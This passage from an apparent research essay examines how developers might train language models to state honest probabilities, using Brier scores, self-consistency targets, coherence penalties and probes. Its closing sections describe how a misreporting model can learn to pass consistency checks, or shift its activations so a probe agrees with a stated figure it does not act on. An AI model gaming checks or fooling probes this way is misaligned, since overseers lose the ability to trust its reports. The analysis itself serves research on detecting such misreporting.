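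Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess, but the argument also works for credences. If the reward is a Brier score based on the evaluator's verdict, the agent does best to state its credence that the evaluator will record the event as having happened. For the bridge, this nearly equals its credence that the bridge will reopen, since anyone can see whether traffic is crossing. But if someone asks whether the contractor bribed an inspector, the agent might have a credence of 0.4 that this happened and of 0.1 that anyone will ever establish it. Training on questions like the one about the bridge would reward the habit of stating the first kind of credence as much as the habit of stating the second. The two habits would lead to different answers only on questions like the one about the bribe, where nobody can grade the answer.

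Even an infallible evaluator would not fully solve the problem for forecasts. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose information settles the question. But in March, no information settles whether the bridge will reopen by May, so this result does not apply. The outcome can show that a flat "It will reopen" was false, but not that "70 per cent" differed from the agent's credence.

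### Training on the model's own signals

A developer could instead train the model to state a number that matches something measured in it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state how reliably it could answer trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times. The training target was 95 per cent if all ten answers were right, 5 per cent if none was, and something in between otherwise. The targets are based on the number of right answers, so they depend on an answer key as well as the model's behaviour.

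Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli had registered a plan to train it only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.509, and the plan required him to stop.

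Cacioli then ran an unplanned version with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, it was 0.501. The retrained model had learned to sort its answers, but its figures were much too extreme. It almost always said either 5 or 95 per cent, and it was right 22.3 per cent of the time when it said 5 and 77.1 per cent when it said 95. Its overall accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. In about 85 per cent of the training questions, the ten answers had been all right or all wrong, so few targets fell in the middle of the range, where many forecasts of unique events belong.

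Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first trained a model's confidence without using known answers. For more than 560,000 questions, they measured the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer, and trained its confidence to match. They then adjusted the confidence using 1,000 questions with known answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.712 after the first stage and 0.844 after the second. Skipping the first stage lowered the final AUROC to 0.734, while using all the known answers in the second stage raised it only slightly, to 0.865.

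Ni and colleagues call this honesty alignment, but their goal is calibration, meaning a confidence equal to the model's chance of being right. If agreement among samples were the model's credence, the first stage would teach an honest report, and the second would replace it with a more accurate number that no longer matched the credence. The confidence also comes from a small component they added, which reads the activations at the end of the question. Like a probe, this component produces a number without changing what the assistant tells the user.

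### Rewarding coherence

A developer can also train a model to be coherent without knowing the outcomes, so the training could include questions about 2040. The developer might ask in separate sessions for the probability that the bridge will reopen and the probability that it will not, then penalise the squared difference between their sum and 1. If the model says 60 per cent both times, the sum is 1.2 and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04.

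Any two answers that add up to 100 per cent would remove the penalty, whether they are 60 and 40, 50 and 50, or 90 and 10. If the model's credence that the bridge will reopen is 0.6 and it misread the word "not", only 60 and 40 is honest, but the other pairs earn the same reward. A model that always says 50 per cent passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. A model that picks one possible future, then gives 100 per cent to everything in it and zero to everything else, passes all ten.

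A developer would therefore have to combine coherence with another reward, such as a Brier score on settled questions. Coherence could then extend what the model learns from those questions to ones that nobody can score yet. For example, a coherent model that has learned to give a well-founded 70 per cent to the bridge reopening by May must give at least 70 per cent to the bridge reopening by 2040. Damani and colleagues found that some coherence came from the Brier penalty alone. When their model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them added up to about 1 on the kind of question it had trained on, but to more than 1 on other kinds.

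### When a test becomes a target

Using a test as a reward makes the test less informative, because a model can learn to pass it without becoming honest. Suppose 90 per cent of honest models and 30 per cent of misreporting models pass a consistency check. If a model is equally likely to be honest or misreporting, a pass raises the probability that it is honest from 50 to 75 per cent. Developers then train their models on the check until 95 per cent of the honest ones and 85 per cent of the misreporting ones pass. Now a pass raises the probability only to 53 per cent.

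Probes have the same weakness. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so they suggest studying feedback from inside the network in future work. A developer might penalise any gap between the stated probability and a probe's reading. If the stated probability is 80 per cent and the probe's reading is 55, training can close the gap by changing the stated probability to 55. But it can also change the activations until the probe's reading is 80, while the model still states 80 and acts on 55.

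Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training. For example, they could reward Brier scores on settled questions and reserve decisions at different thresholds for testing. After training, they could fit a new probe to other layers. But if they train twenty versions of a model and release the one that does best on the reserved test, they have made that test a target too.

Failing the consistency check can remain informative after passing it has lost most of its value as evidence. In the example, 5 per cent of honest models and 15 per cent of misreporting ones still fail after training, so a misreporting model is three times as likely to fail as an honest one.
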